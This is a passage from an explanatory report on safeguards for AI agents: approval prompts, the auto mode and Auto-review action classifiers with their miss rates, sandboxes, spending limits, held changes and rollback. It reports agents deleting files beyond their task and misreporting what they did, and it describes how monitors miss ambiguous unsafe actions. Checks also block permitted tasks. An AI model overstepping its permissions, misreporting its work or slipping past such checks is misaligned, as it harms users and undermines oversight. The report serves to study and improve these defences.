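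Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to send Northfield a photo of her electricity meter. The assistant decides to share the whole folder that contains it. A poor prompt would read:

> The assistant wants to update sharing settings. Allow?

A better one would read:

> **Share the folder "Home" with anyone who has the link?**
>
> Your request: "Send Northfield the photo of my meter."
>
> Files affected: 214, including 31 bank statements
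>
> Who can see them: anyone who gets the link, without signing in
>
> Can you undo it? You can switch off the link, but you can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
>
> Buttons: "Share 214 files" or "Don't share"

Ruth can now see that the action goes far beyond her request. The harness should take these facts from the tool call and the folder, not from the agent's description, because an agent with a wrong belief will repeat it in the prompt. The most common error Zhou and colleagues saw in their exploratory study was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the list of actions gave a start date of July 4th while the screen showed July 9th.

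### Tested advice and convention

The experiment by Hossain's team supports showing the exact action together with the user's own words and the relevant history. It didn't separately test the better prompt's number of files, audience or statement about undoing, so their individual effects are unknown.

| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ask about a missing goal before or soon after starting | Experiments, mostly with simulated users |
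| Name the exact target in the request | Experiment with coding agents |
| Show the exact action, the original request and relevant earlier steps | Experiment with 80 people |
| Organise those facts around the consequence | Same experiment, but the added benefit is uncertain |
| Add early checks to long tasks | Experiment with 48 people and an error-prone simulated agent |
| Ask for approval of a plan | Usage data: people reject 39% of plans, but not necessarily the bad ones |
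| State whether an action is permanent, and name the action on the button | Convention |
| Ask for a second confirmation of serious actions | Convention, with some evidence against it |

*User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon's Cloudscape Design System, gives designers the conventions for asking a user to approve an agent's action. It recommends listing each affected item by its unique identifier, saying whether the change is permanent, labelling a button "Delete" if it deletes something, and explaining how to do the task by hand if the user declines. Most of this is sensible, but the guidance cites no experiments.

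In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who wanted no interruptions while an agent searched their files still wanted to see an email before the agent sent it. This preference fits the rule about when to ask, since a wrong search does little harm and nobody can unsend an email. But wanting a preview doesn't show that people would spot mistakes in the email.

Cloudscape Design System also advises designers to require additional confirmation for irreversible actions. But in older research on browser warnings, extra clicks did little to change people's minds, so a second prompt that repeats the first will probably catch few additional errors. It is more likely to catch them if it shows something new, such as the 31 bank statements.

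## Can an automatic check replace the user's approval?

Some agents now let an action classifier, like the one in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, approve or block each action instead of asking the user. The classifier's miss rate is the share of bad actions it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code. In April, independent researchers tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, and it allowed 81% of the unsafe actions.

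### How auto mode works

Anthropic described the design in March and has since changed some details. According to the March account and Anthropic's current documentation, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules the user has set for particular commands. It suspends rules that would permit almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. If the call only reads something or edits a file in the project folder, it usually goes ahead without review.
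3. Claude Code sends most other calls to the classifier, along with the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the results its tools returned.
4. The classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
5. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. The action is stopped only if the second answer is also to block.

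Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because a persuasive but wrong justification could mislead the classifier. It leaves out tool results so that the classifier doesn't read instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it removed the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results, the classifier missed fewer overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

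However, the classifier can't check the facts. If it had reviewed Ruth's payment, it would have received her request and a proposed payment of $96 to the account ending in 4471, but not the bill or the list of payees. A payment to the correct account would have looked equally plausible. The classifier could have stopped this mistake only with a rule that also stopped correct payments.

The default rules on destruction block mass deletion of cloud storage and irreversible loss of files that existed before the session. They also block clearing a shared temporary folder with a broad pattern instead of named files. Before running a command that could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

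The data-sharing rules block sending sensitive data to outside services. They also block personal details in messages, unless the user has authorised sharing those details with that recipient. When the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak if the destination is public.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. The user can clear many blocks by approving the action, but the approval must be specific. For example, if the user says "you can force-push" without naming the branch (the line of work), the agent still isn't permitted to overwrite the project's shared history. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user directly. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

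Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier then blocks matching actions that the default rules would allow. But it rereads the limits from the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that set it, as happened with Summer Yue's email agent. Anthropic recommends a stored "deny" rule for any limit that must always hold.

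### Where auto mode is in use

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* states that Enterprise customers of Claude's general work assistant still start with manual approval. According to the guide, auto mode also runs a connected service's tool without review if the user has set that tool to "Always allow", unless the service has marked it as destructive.

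Some actions are off limits whatever permissions the user sets. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, other financial transactions and permanent deletions among the actions the browser agent may not take. An agent following those rules would not have paid Ruth's bill.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond it, such as to use the network or edit files elsewhere. Any harmful action the sandbox allows will run without review.

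The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives tool results and the original agent's visible messages, but not that agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. With this information, a reviewer could have compared the account number on Ruth's bill with the one in the payment request, but it would also have read any instructions planted in the bill.

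After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of three questions.

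In separate tests, the reviewer refused 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been right, since people also approve bad actions. The reviewer missed 9.7% of the overeager actions that OpenAI had created for the test.

### How certain are the March figures?

Anthropic measured the 0.4% false-alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but the 17% miss rate on only 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later.

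A miss rate of 17% means about nine misses out of 52. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The true miss rate on actions of this kind could therefore be half or nearly twice the published figure. The interval for the false-alarm rate is much narrower, roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, because that rate comes from many more calls.

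These intervals account only for chance. Somebody noticed each of the 52 actions, so mistakes as hard to notice as Ruth's are probably underrepresented. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage, so the results may look better than they would on new cases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that companies' own tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

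### Why most blocks can be false alarms

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks will be mistakes if bad actions are rare enough. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is bad. At the March rates, 10,000 calls would produce these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad calls | about 8 | about 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable calls | about 40 | about 9,950 | 9,990 |

Only about one block in six is correct. In general, if b is the share of calls that are bad, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate:

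share of blocks that are correct = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

If one call in 100 were bad, about 68% of the classifier's blocks would be correct. If one in 10,000 were bad, only 2% of blocks would be correct. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but a user would have much less reason to trust its blocks in the second.

The same arithmetic shows why auto mode has two stages. The first stage alone has a miss rate of 6.6% and a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, so in the example it would miss about one bad call instead of two, but block around 850 acceptable calls instead of 40.

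The number of blocks is a poor measure of a classifier's value. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could explain the figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 acceptable calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶).

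### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm does the user little harm if the agent finds another way to continue, and more if the task stops. In July 2025, before auto mode or Auto-review existed, Lee (*ChatGPT Agent*, 2025) asked OpenAI's agent to fill an online basket at Harris Teeter, a grocery chain that Kroger owns. The store's login page was on Kroger's website. An automatic check blocked the page because, according to the error message, the user had never asked to log in to Kroger. The agent gave up after six minutes.

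Lee solved the problem with one sentence, telling the agent to let him log in to the Harris Teeter website. In another task, a check blocked Amazon on the grounds that he had never asked to visit it or buy a light bulb, although he had asked for both. Lee could easily correct these false alarms because he was at his computer. If he had left the agent to work overnight, he would have found an unfinished task in the morning.

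### Did auto mode reduce harm in real use?

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

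The two groups may not have been comparable. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic told them that auto mode was no substitute for careful review on high-stakes systems. One of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed normally uses auto mode but checks every tool call himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, the agent will have more chances to do serious harm in sessions with manual approval, and those sessions could have a higher rate of harm even if people and the classifier caught the same share of mistakes.

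The selection of flagged sessions could also distort the result. Suppose 63 of 100,000 sessions in each mode caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the risk per session was the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions took place in each mode or how many it flagged. The selection could instead hide part of auto mode's advantage.

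Random assignment to the two modes would give stronger evidence. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people and the classifier judged the same commands, which avoided the problem of different tasks, but those commands were clearly dangerous.

### What happens with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim was clear but the limits often were not. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. In one request, the user says that their old job for a certain ticket "could use attention". The agent must leave alone similar jobs that belong to other tickets or other people.

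Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions.

Many actions never reached the classifier, which was part of the problem. Agents made 93 of the changes by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode permits without review, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. In the test environment, some of these files listed the jobs or stored objects, so editing the list had the same effect as cancelling or deleting them. Such edits would do less harm in a project whose files don't control a live system. But the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions among the 160 it did review.

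| Test | Bad actions tested | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's March test | Overeager actions that someone had noticed | 17% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review test | Overeager actions created for the test | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | Unsafe actions on ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | The same, including unreviewed file edits | 81.0% | 19.8% |

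These rates don't contradict each other, because a miss rate depends on which bad actions the test includes. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of obvious violations and 80% of ambiguous ones. If nine in ten bad actions are obvious, its overall miss rate is 17% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80%). If only half are obvious, the same classifier misses 45%. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the gap to different workloads and say that their result doesn't show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

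AmPermBench is therefore poor evidence of how often auto mode fails on an average day, but it shows a weakness that is not visible in the 17% figure. Auto mode helped only slightly overall in this test. Sonnet 4.6 safely completed 29.7% of the tasks with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. Most of the improvement came from requests to restart services, where the safe completion rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

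Vague requests also make bad actions more common. In the software maintenance tasks that Ji and colleagues tested later, agents acted on the wrong target or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. The check may therefore be least reliable when a user gives vague instructions, which is also when the user depends on it most.

Naming the exact target makes such errors less likely, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to catch. On AmPermBench, auto mode missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered the broadest group. The researchers suggest that a command affecting one item looks routine, while a long list attracts scrutiny. Differences between task types explain part of this pattern.

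Auto mode has changed since the test. Its default rules now cover commands that affect other people's jobs on a shared cluster, and deleting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. These rules address several situations in AmPermBench, so the current version may do better. Most edits to project files still skip the classifier.

In adversarial tests, Anthropic and Trębacz and colleagues both found that their checks stopped most attacks but not all.

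### When to let the check decide

Whether an automatic check should replace the user's approval depends on how carefully the user would read the prompts and how much a missed error would cost. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions for Ruth, ten of them bad, and that with manual approval she would have to answer 720 prompts, as in OpenAI's example. Each answer takes $0.50 worth of her time. Suppose also that the automatic check has the error rates from Anthropic's March test and that, in the worst case, every block leads to a question.

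| Who decides | Questions for Ruth | Cost of her time | Bad actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, if she catches every bad action | 720 | $360 | 0 |
| Ruth, if she catches 13.6% | 720 | $360 | 8.6 |
| The automatic check | Up to 48 | Up to $24 | 1.7 |

If Ruth would catch only 13.6% of bad actions, like the paid testers, the check saves her time and prevents more harm than she would. But if she would catch them all, the check saves her at least $336 and lets through 1.7 more bad actions, so it is worth using only if a missed action costs her less than about $200 on average. That exact threshold is unreliable, because the example combines figures from two products with an assumed number of bad actions. If the check missed 81% of bad actions, as on AmPermBench, about eight would go ahead, only slightly fewer than if Ruth reviewed the actions herself and caught 13.6%.

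Anthropic similarly suggests that users watch closely or consider manual approval when work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Some experienced users already divide their work this way. A platform engineering manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

Users of Claude's apps can make this choice for a single tool by setting it to "Always ask", an option Anthropic is still rolling out. With a similar setting, Ruth could approve each payment herself and let the automatic check review searches and filing.

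## How can the damage from a missed error be limited or undone?

Approval prompts and action classifiers prevent harm only if a person or a model recognises the error. Other safeguards work even when the error goes unnoticed, by restricting what the agent can reach, capping how much it can do, delaying its actions, or keeping copies it can't destroy. These safeguards protect files well but do much less for a sent email or a completed payment.

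*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 public reports, found that where the outcome was known, users could easily reverse 31% of the harm and could reverse another 29% with substantial effort, but 40% was permanent. The true permanent share may be lower, because people are probably more likely to post about permanent losses. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases.

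### Which actions can be undone

How far the damage can be limited or undone depends on whether a good copy exists and whether anyone else has already seen or used the result. The table applies the reversibility classes of Waghmare and Sufi to five common actions. A "tracked" file is one whose earlier versions Git stores.

| Action | Usual class | Way to recover | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
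| Editing a tracked file | Restorable | Bring back the last saved version | Unsaved work from before the edit is lost |
| Deleting an untracked file | Restorable from a separate copy, otherwise hard to recover or irreversible | Trash, backup or recovery software | Anything newer than the copy is lost |
| Changing a shared record | Restorable until someone relies on it | Put the old value back | Colleagues may have acted on the wrong value |
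| Sending an email | Irreversible | Send a correction | The recipient has the original |
| Transferring money | Compensable if the recipient returns it, otherwise hard to recover | Ask for a refund | Delay, fees and missed payments |

One mistake can belong in two rows. If Ruth's assistant shares her folder of bank statements, Ruth can restore the folder's old settings in seconds, but Waghmare and Sufi would not count that as undoing the disclosure.

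### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the files and networks that an agent's commands can reach. The operating system enforces the limits, so they hold even if the model misunderstands its task. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can change files only in the project folder and contact only approved internet addresses. If a command needs more access, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this, and the figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. In 112 simple file tasks from the independent YOLO study, Codex, which has its sandbox on by default, averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code, where the sandbox is optional. The two products differ in other ways too, so the sandbox may not explain the whole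 gap.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic says each new capability needs configuring, and anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports. Some blocked legitimate tasks, such as running a project's tests, and the repeated requests to work outside the sandbox led users to turn it off.

A virtual machine, which simulates a separate computer, gives stronger isolation but has greater drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside one, so any startup failure made Cowork unusable. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor what the agent did inside it.

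Even a well-configured sandbox doesn't protect the files the agent is supposed to work on. In the YOLO study, 42% of cases involved harm outside the project folder, so most of the harm occurred where a typical sandbox would have allowed it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file-editing tools and connections to outside services run outside the sandbox, so it wouldn't stop a mistaken email sent through such a connection.

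Some products have no published measurements. NVIDIA says its OpenShell sandbox blocks everything the user hasn't allowed and enforces its rules outside the agent, but gives no figures for how often the sandbox prevents harm or interrupts useful work.

### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

A sandbox controls where an agent can act, while permissions control what it can do there. In Claude Cowork, a folder can be set to read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last setting would have saved Davidov's family photos if it had covered their folder, but it wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting a photo with an empty file. In the YOLO study, overwriting and other unwanted writes made up 44% of the harm, and deletions made up 39%.

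Credentials can also be restricted. Claude Code's web version keeps the user's Git password outside the sandbox and gives the agent a limited credential instead. A separate program checks each upload and allows it only if it goes to the branch set for that session. The token that PocketOS's agent found had no such restriction.

A short-lived credential expires after a session or a set time, so an agent can't use it months later for an unrelated task. Cowork gives each session its own token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. But expiry doesn't prevent fast mistakes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, much less time than any usable token lasts.

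Narrow permissions could have prevented Ruth's wrong payment. If her bank had let the assistant pay only the account ending in 8052, its request to pay the old account would have failed. But Ruth would have to update the permission whenever she changed supplier, and the assistant could not pay the new supplier until she did. The permission would also not stop the assistant from paying the right company twice.

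### Limits on spending and volume

The case for spending limits rests on arithmetic more than on experiments. The $150 cap described earlier limits each payment by Ruth's assistant, but 20 wrong payments could still cost her $3,000. A limit on the total per month gives her a firmer guarantee:

largest possible loss = monthly limit × months before someone notices

With a $400 monthly limit on her agent's payments, Ruth can lose at most $400 if she checks her statement every month, or $1,200 if she checks every three months. The limit also blocks her $1,200 rent, so she would have to pay that herself, and it doesn't stop a $96 payment to the wrong account.

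Volume limits apply the same idea to the number of files an agent deletes or messages it sends. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent's commands on a copy of the user's files and counts the deletions before applying them to the originals. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the limit allowed, so the system discarded the whole batch. A limit set too low would interrupt legitimate clean-ups, and no volume limit can detect the deletion of one irreplaceable file.

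### Holding changes for release

An agent can save an email as a draft for the user to send, which lets the user correct or delete it before it goes out. This slows the agent down when its next step depends on a reply, because it has to wait for the user to send the email first. If the user sends every draft without reading it, any errors will still reach the recipients.

*Cordon* holds outgoing messages and requests in a queue until the task is ready to finish, then checks them together with the file changes. It can therefore catch a harmful combination of steps that each looked acceptable, such as reading a log that contains a password and then posting a summary of it. In testing, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before they took effect. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five too late. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the weaknesses that *Cordon*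 addresses, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work in ordinary use.

*Atomix* (2026) shows why holding a message is better than trying to undo it. The researchers had agents start sending emails and other messages, then called off the task for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a failed tool. A system that relied on corrective actions let messages escape in four of the five cases. Restoring an earlier checkpoint and retrying let them escape in two, because the retry sent them again. Holding depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the actions so that the system didn't hold them, messages escaped in three of the five cases.

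YoloFS, the file system built for the YOLO study, holds file changes in a similar way. The agent sees its edits in place, but the original files stay untouched until the user accepts the changes, which the agent can't do itself. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 routine commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, as when a script copied the source code to a new location and deleted the original.

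Those last three changes were still waiting for the user's decision, so no original file was lost. But the study didn't test whether real users would have rejected them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot. On the 112 simple tasks, YoloFS reduced Claude Code's prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with almost the same success rate.

### Trash folders, snapshots and rollback

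The simplest undo is a trash folder, which keeps deleted files for a time. It uses disk space, and private files stay on the computer after the user thinks they are gone. It also doesn't keep overwritten files, and typed commands often bypass it, as Davidov found.

A snapshot records the state of a set of files so that software can restore it later. The delay can be small. The prototype in *Shall We Approve?* added about half a second per command, or 100 seconds over 200 commands, to take a snapshot, watch the command's effects and then keep them. For a blocked command, the total was about 1.5 seconds, including the rollback. Another prototype, in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), added about 1.8 seconds per operation.

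Restoring files isn't enough to get a task back on track, because the agent may still believe whatever led it astray. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restored both the files and the agent's history to the same point, and added a note about what had gone wrong. They tested this with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks:

| What the system restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
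| Nothing; the agent carried on | 62.2% |
| Files, history and a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files and a note, but not the history | 65.9% |
| Files and history, but no note | 51.2% |
| History and a note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. An agent with no note can repeat its mistake, and an agent whose files don't match its history works from false information.

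The researchers also took 50 attempts that had already failed repeatedly and restarted each one from the point of failure. The agent completed 15 of them with rollback and four without it. In both tests, a program showed the agent which requirement its work had failed to meet, which gave it a reason to go back. Ruth's assistant would have had no such reason, because it received a genuine bank confirmation.

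Wang and colleagues estimated how often rollback could help teams of agents. They had Claude read 95 failed attempts, and it judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or rule that the restored agents would have followed again. There is still little evidence on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a review of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, describes rollback as the rarest capability.

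The security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature that it says can roll back changes to files, databases and settings. IT Brew's article on the feature gives only the company's description. A Rubrik manager warned that bank transfers and other actions outside a customer's control are harder to reverse.

### Why a refund doesn't restore the original state

When software can't restore an earlier state, it can sometimes take a compensating action, a new step that offsets the original one. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensating actions in agents to the saga, a database technique from 1987. In a saga, each step of a long job has a matching step that counteracts it, and if the job fails, the software runs the matching steps in reverse order.

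Suppose Ruth's assistant books an $80 train ticket and a $120 hotel room for a concert, and the concert is cancelled. The assistant cancels the room for a $30 fee, then the train ticket for a full refund. Ruth again has no bookings, but she is $30 poorer. If the concert is reinstated for the same night, the room may cost more or be gone.

Compensation also can't reverse what other people have learned or done. Someone who receives a correction to an email has still read the original. Returning Ruth's $96 doesn't cancel the late fee unless the supplier agrees. In some systems a language model writes the compensating steps, so they can contain mistakes too. For simple records, a script can avoid this by saving an "undo file" with the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. A PwC adviser described this method to IT Brew.

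Rollback can cause a second payment. If software returns Ruth's assistant to the point just before it paid, her $96 is still gone, but the assistant's history no longer shows the payment, so it may send another $96. Banks and shops often guard against duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the retry may not carry the original key. The harness therefore needs its own record of payments that rollback cannot change.

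### What would have saved the 48,000 files?

In the September deletion, the agent's clean-up script followed Windows junctions out of the test folder and into the developer's working files. The table estimates what each safeguard would have done.

| Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Sandbox that made the working files read-only | Blocks the deletion, if it checks where each junction leads |
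| Limit of 8,000 deletions, checked in advance | Stops the script before it deletes anything |
| The same limit, counted during the deletion | Stops the script after about 15 seconds, with at least 668 working files lost |
| Holding all changes for review | Keeps the originals until the developer accepts the changes |
| Recycle Bin | No help unless the script moves files there |
| Git history on the same computer | Lost with the files |
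| Git history on GitHub | Keeps every version the developer has uploaded |

The first row depends on the software working out where a link leads before it checks whether the agent may go there. Anthropic warns that otherwise a link inside an allowed folder can lead outside it. This developer could not have used either of the two research systems that hold changes, since YoloFS runs only on Linux and the *Cordon* prototype only on macOS and Linux.

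Git failed because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder called `.git`, usually inside the project, so anything that can delete the project can delete its history too. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) also distinguishes a Git repository from an independent backup. To save time, *Cordon* leaves the `.git` folder out of some of its snapshots, so users should also check what a snapshot includes.

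A copy on GitHub, on an unplugged drive or in online storage that keeps old versions would have survived, because the script deleted only files it could reach through the computer's folders. Windows snapshots might also have helped, if any existed. Each copy would have lacked any changes the developer made after it was saved.

A remote copy is less safe if the agent has permission to delete it. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote Git repository. PocketOS lost its backups because its agent had permission to delete them. An agent may need to add new backups, but it rarely needs to delete old ones, so the user can limit that permission to a separate account that the agent can't use.

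Backups must also be kept for longer than users take to notice errors. In the YOLO study, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, noticed it only later in 10%, and remained unaware of it in 8%. If an agent corrupts a file on 1 March and the user notices on 31 March, a service that keeps backups for 14 days will have only corrupted copies left.

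## Do safeguards give users well-founded confidence?

Backups and undo features help only users who notice that something went wrong, and users who feel sure of an agent's work have little reason to look. Some safeguards therefore show people more of what the agent did. In two small experiments, such displays raised people's confidence, but neither established that people got better at spotting mistakes.

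### Relying too much or too little

A user relies on an agent appropriately by accepting its work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, stresses that this means judging case by case, not trusting or distrusting the system as a whole. A user can go wrong in either direction:

| | The agent's work is right | The agent's work is wrong |
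|---|---|---|
| The user accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The user rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Ruth over-relied on her assistant when she believed its report about the electricity bill. She would have under-relied on it if she had rejected a correct payment and spent an evening sorting that out with her bank.

A user's overall accuracy in judging an agent's work doesn't show whether they tend to accept errors or reject good work. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right. A user who accepts everything makes the right decision 90% of the time but catches no errors. Another user catches eight of the ten errors but rejects eight pieces of good work, so she is also right 90% of the time.

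Researchers therefore need to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of help from the model raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. On those it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

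### How the display affects the verdict

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and records its steps as it works, with screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this. Many participants found the record wordy and repetitive.

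The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements and ticked those the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
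|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to easier questions. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a page.

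In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record and compared this display with the ordinary record. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7. The new display cut the average time from 233 to 221 seconds, and from 271 to 230 seconds when people correctly rejected a wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement.

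The published averages are enough to work out how many verdicts of each kind people gave:

| Answer and verdict | Ordinary record: verdicts | Average confidence | New display: verdicts | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Right, rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |
| Wrong, rejected | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Wrong, accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |

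People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whichever display they used. Accuracy rose only because they judged more of the right answers correctly, including two they had rejected when they used the ordinary record.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases.

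The size of this effect is very uncertain because there were only 11 wrong acceptances per display, and the 95% interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy between the displays.

The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. They suggest that this may have reassured people, but they didn't test the display without ticks.

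### Confidence after the tests pass

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between confidence and success among 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent and had to run automatic tests before handing in the code. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the tests didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

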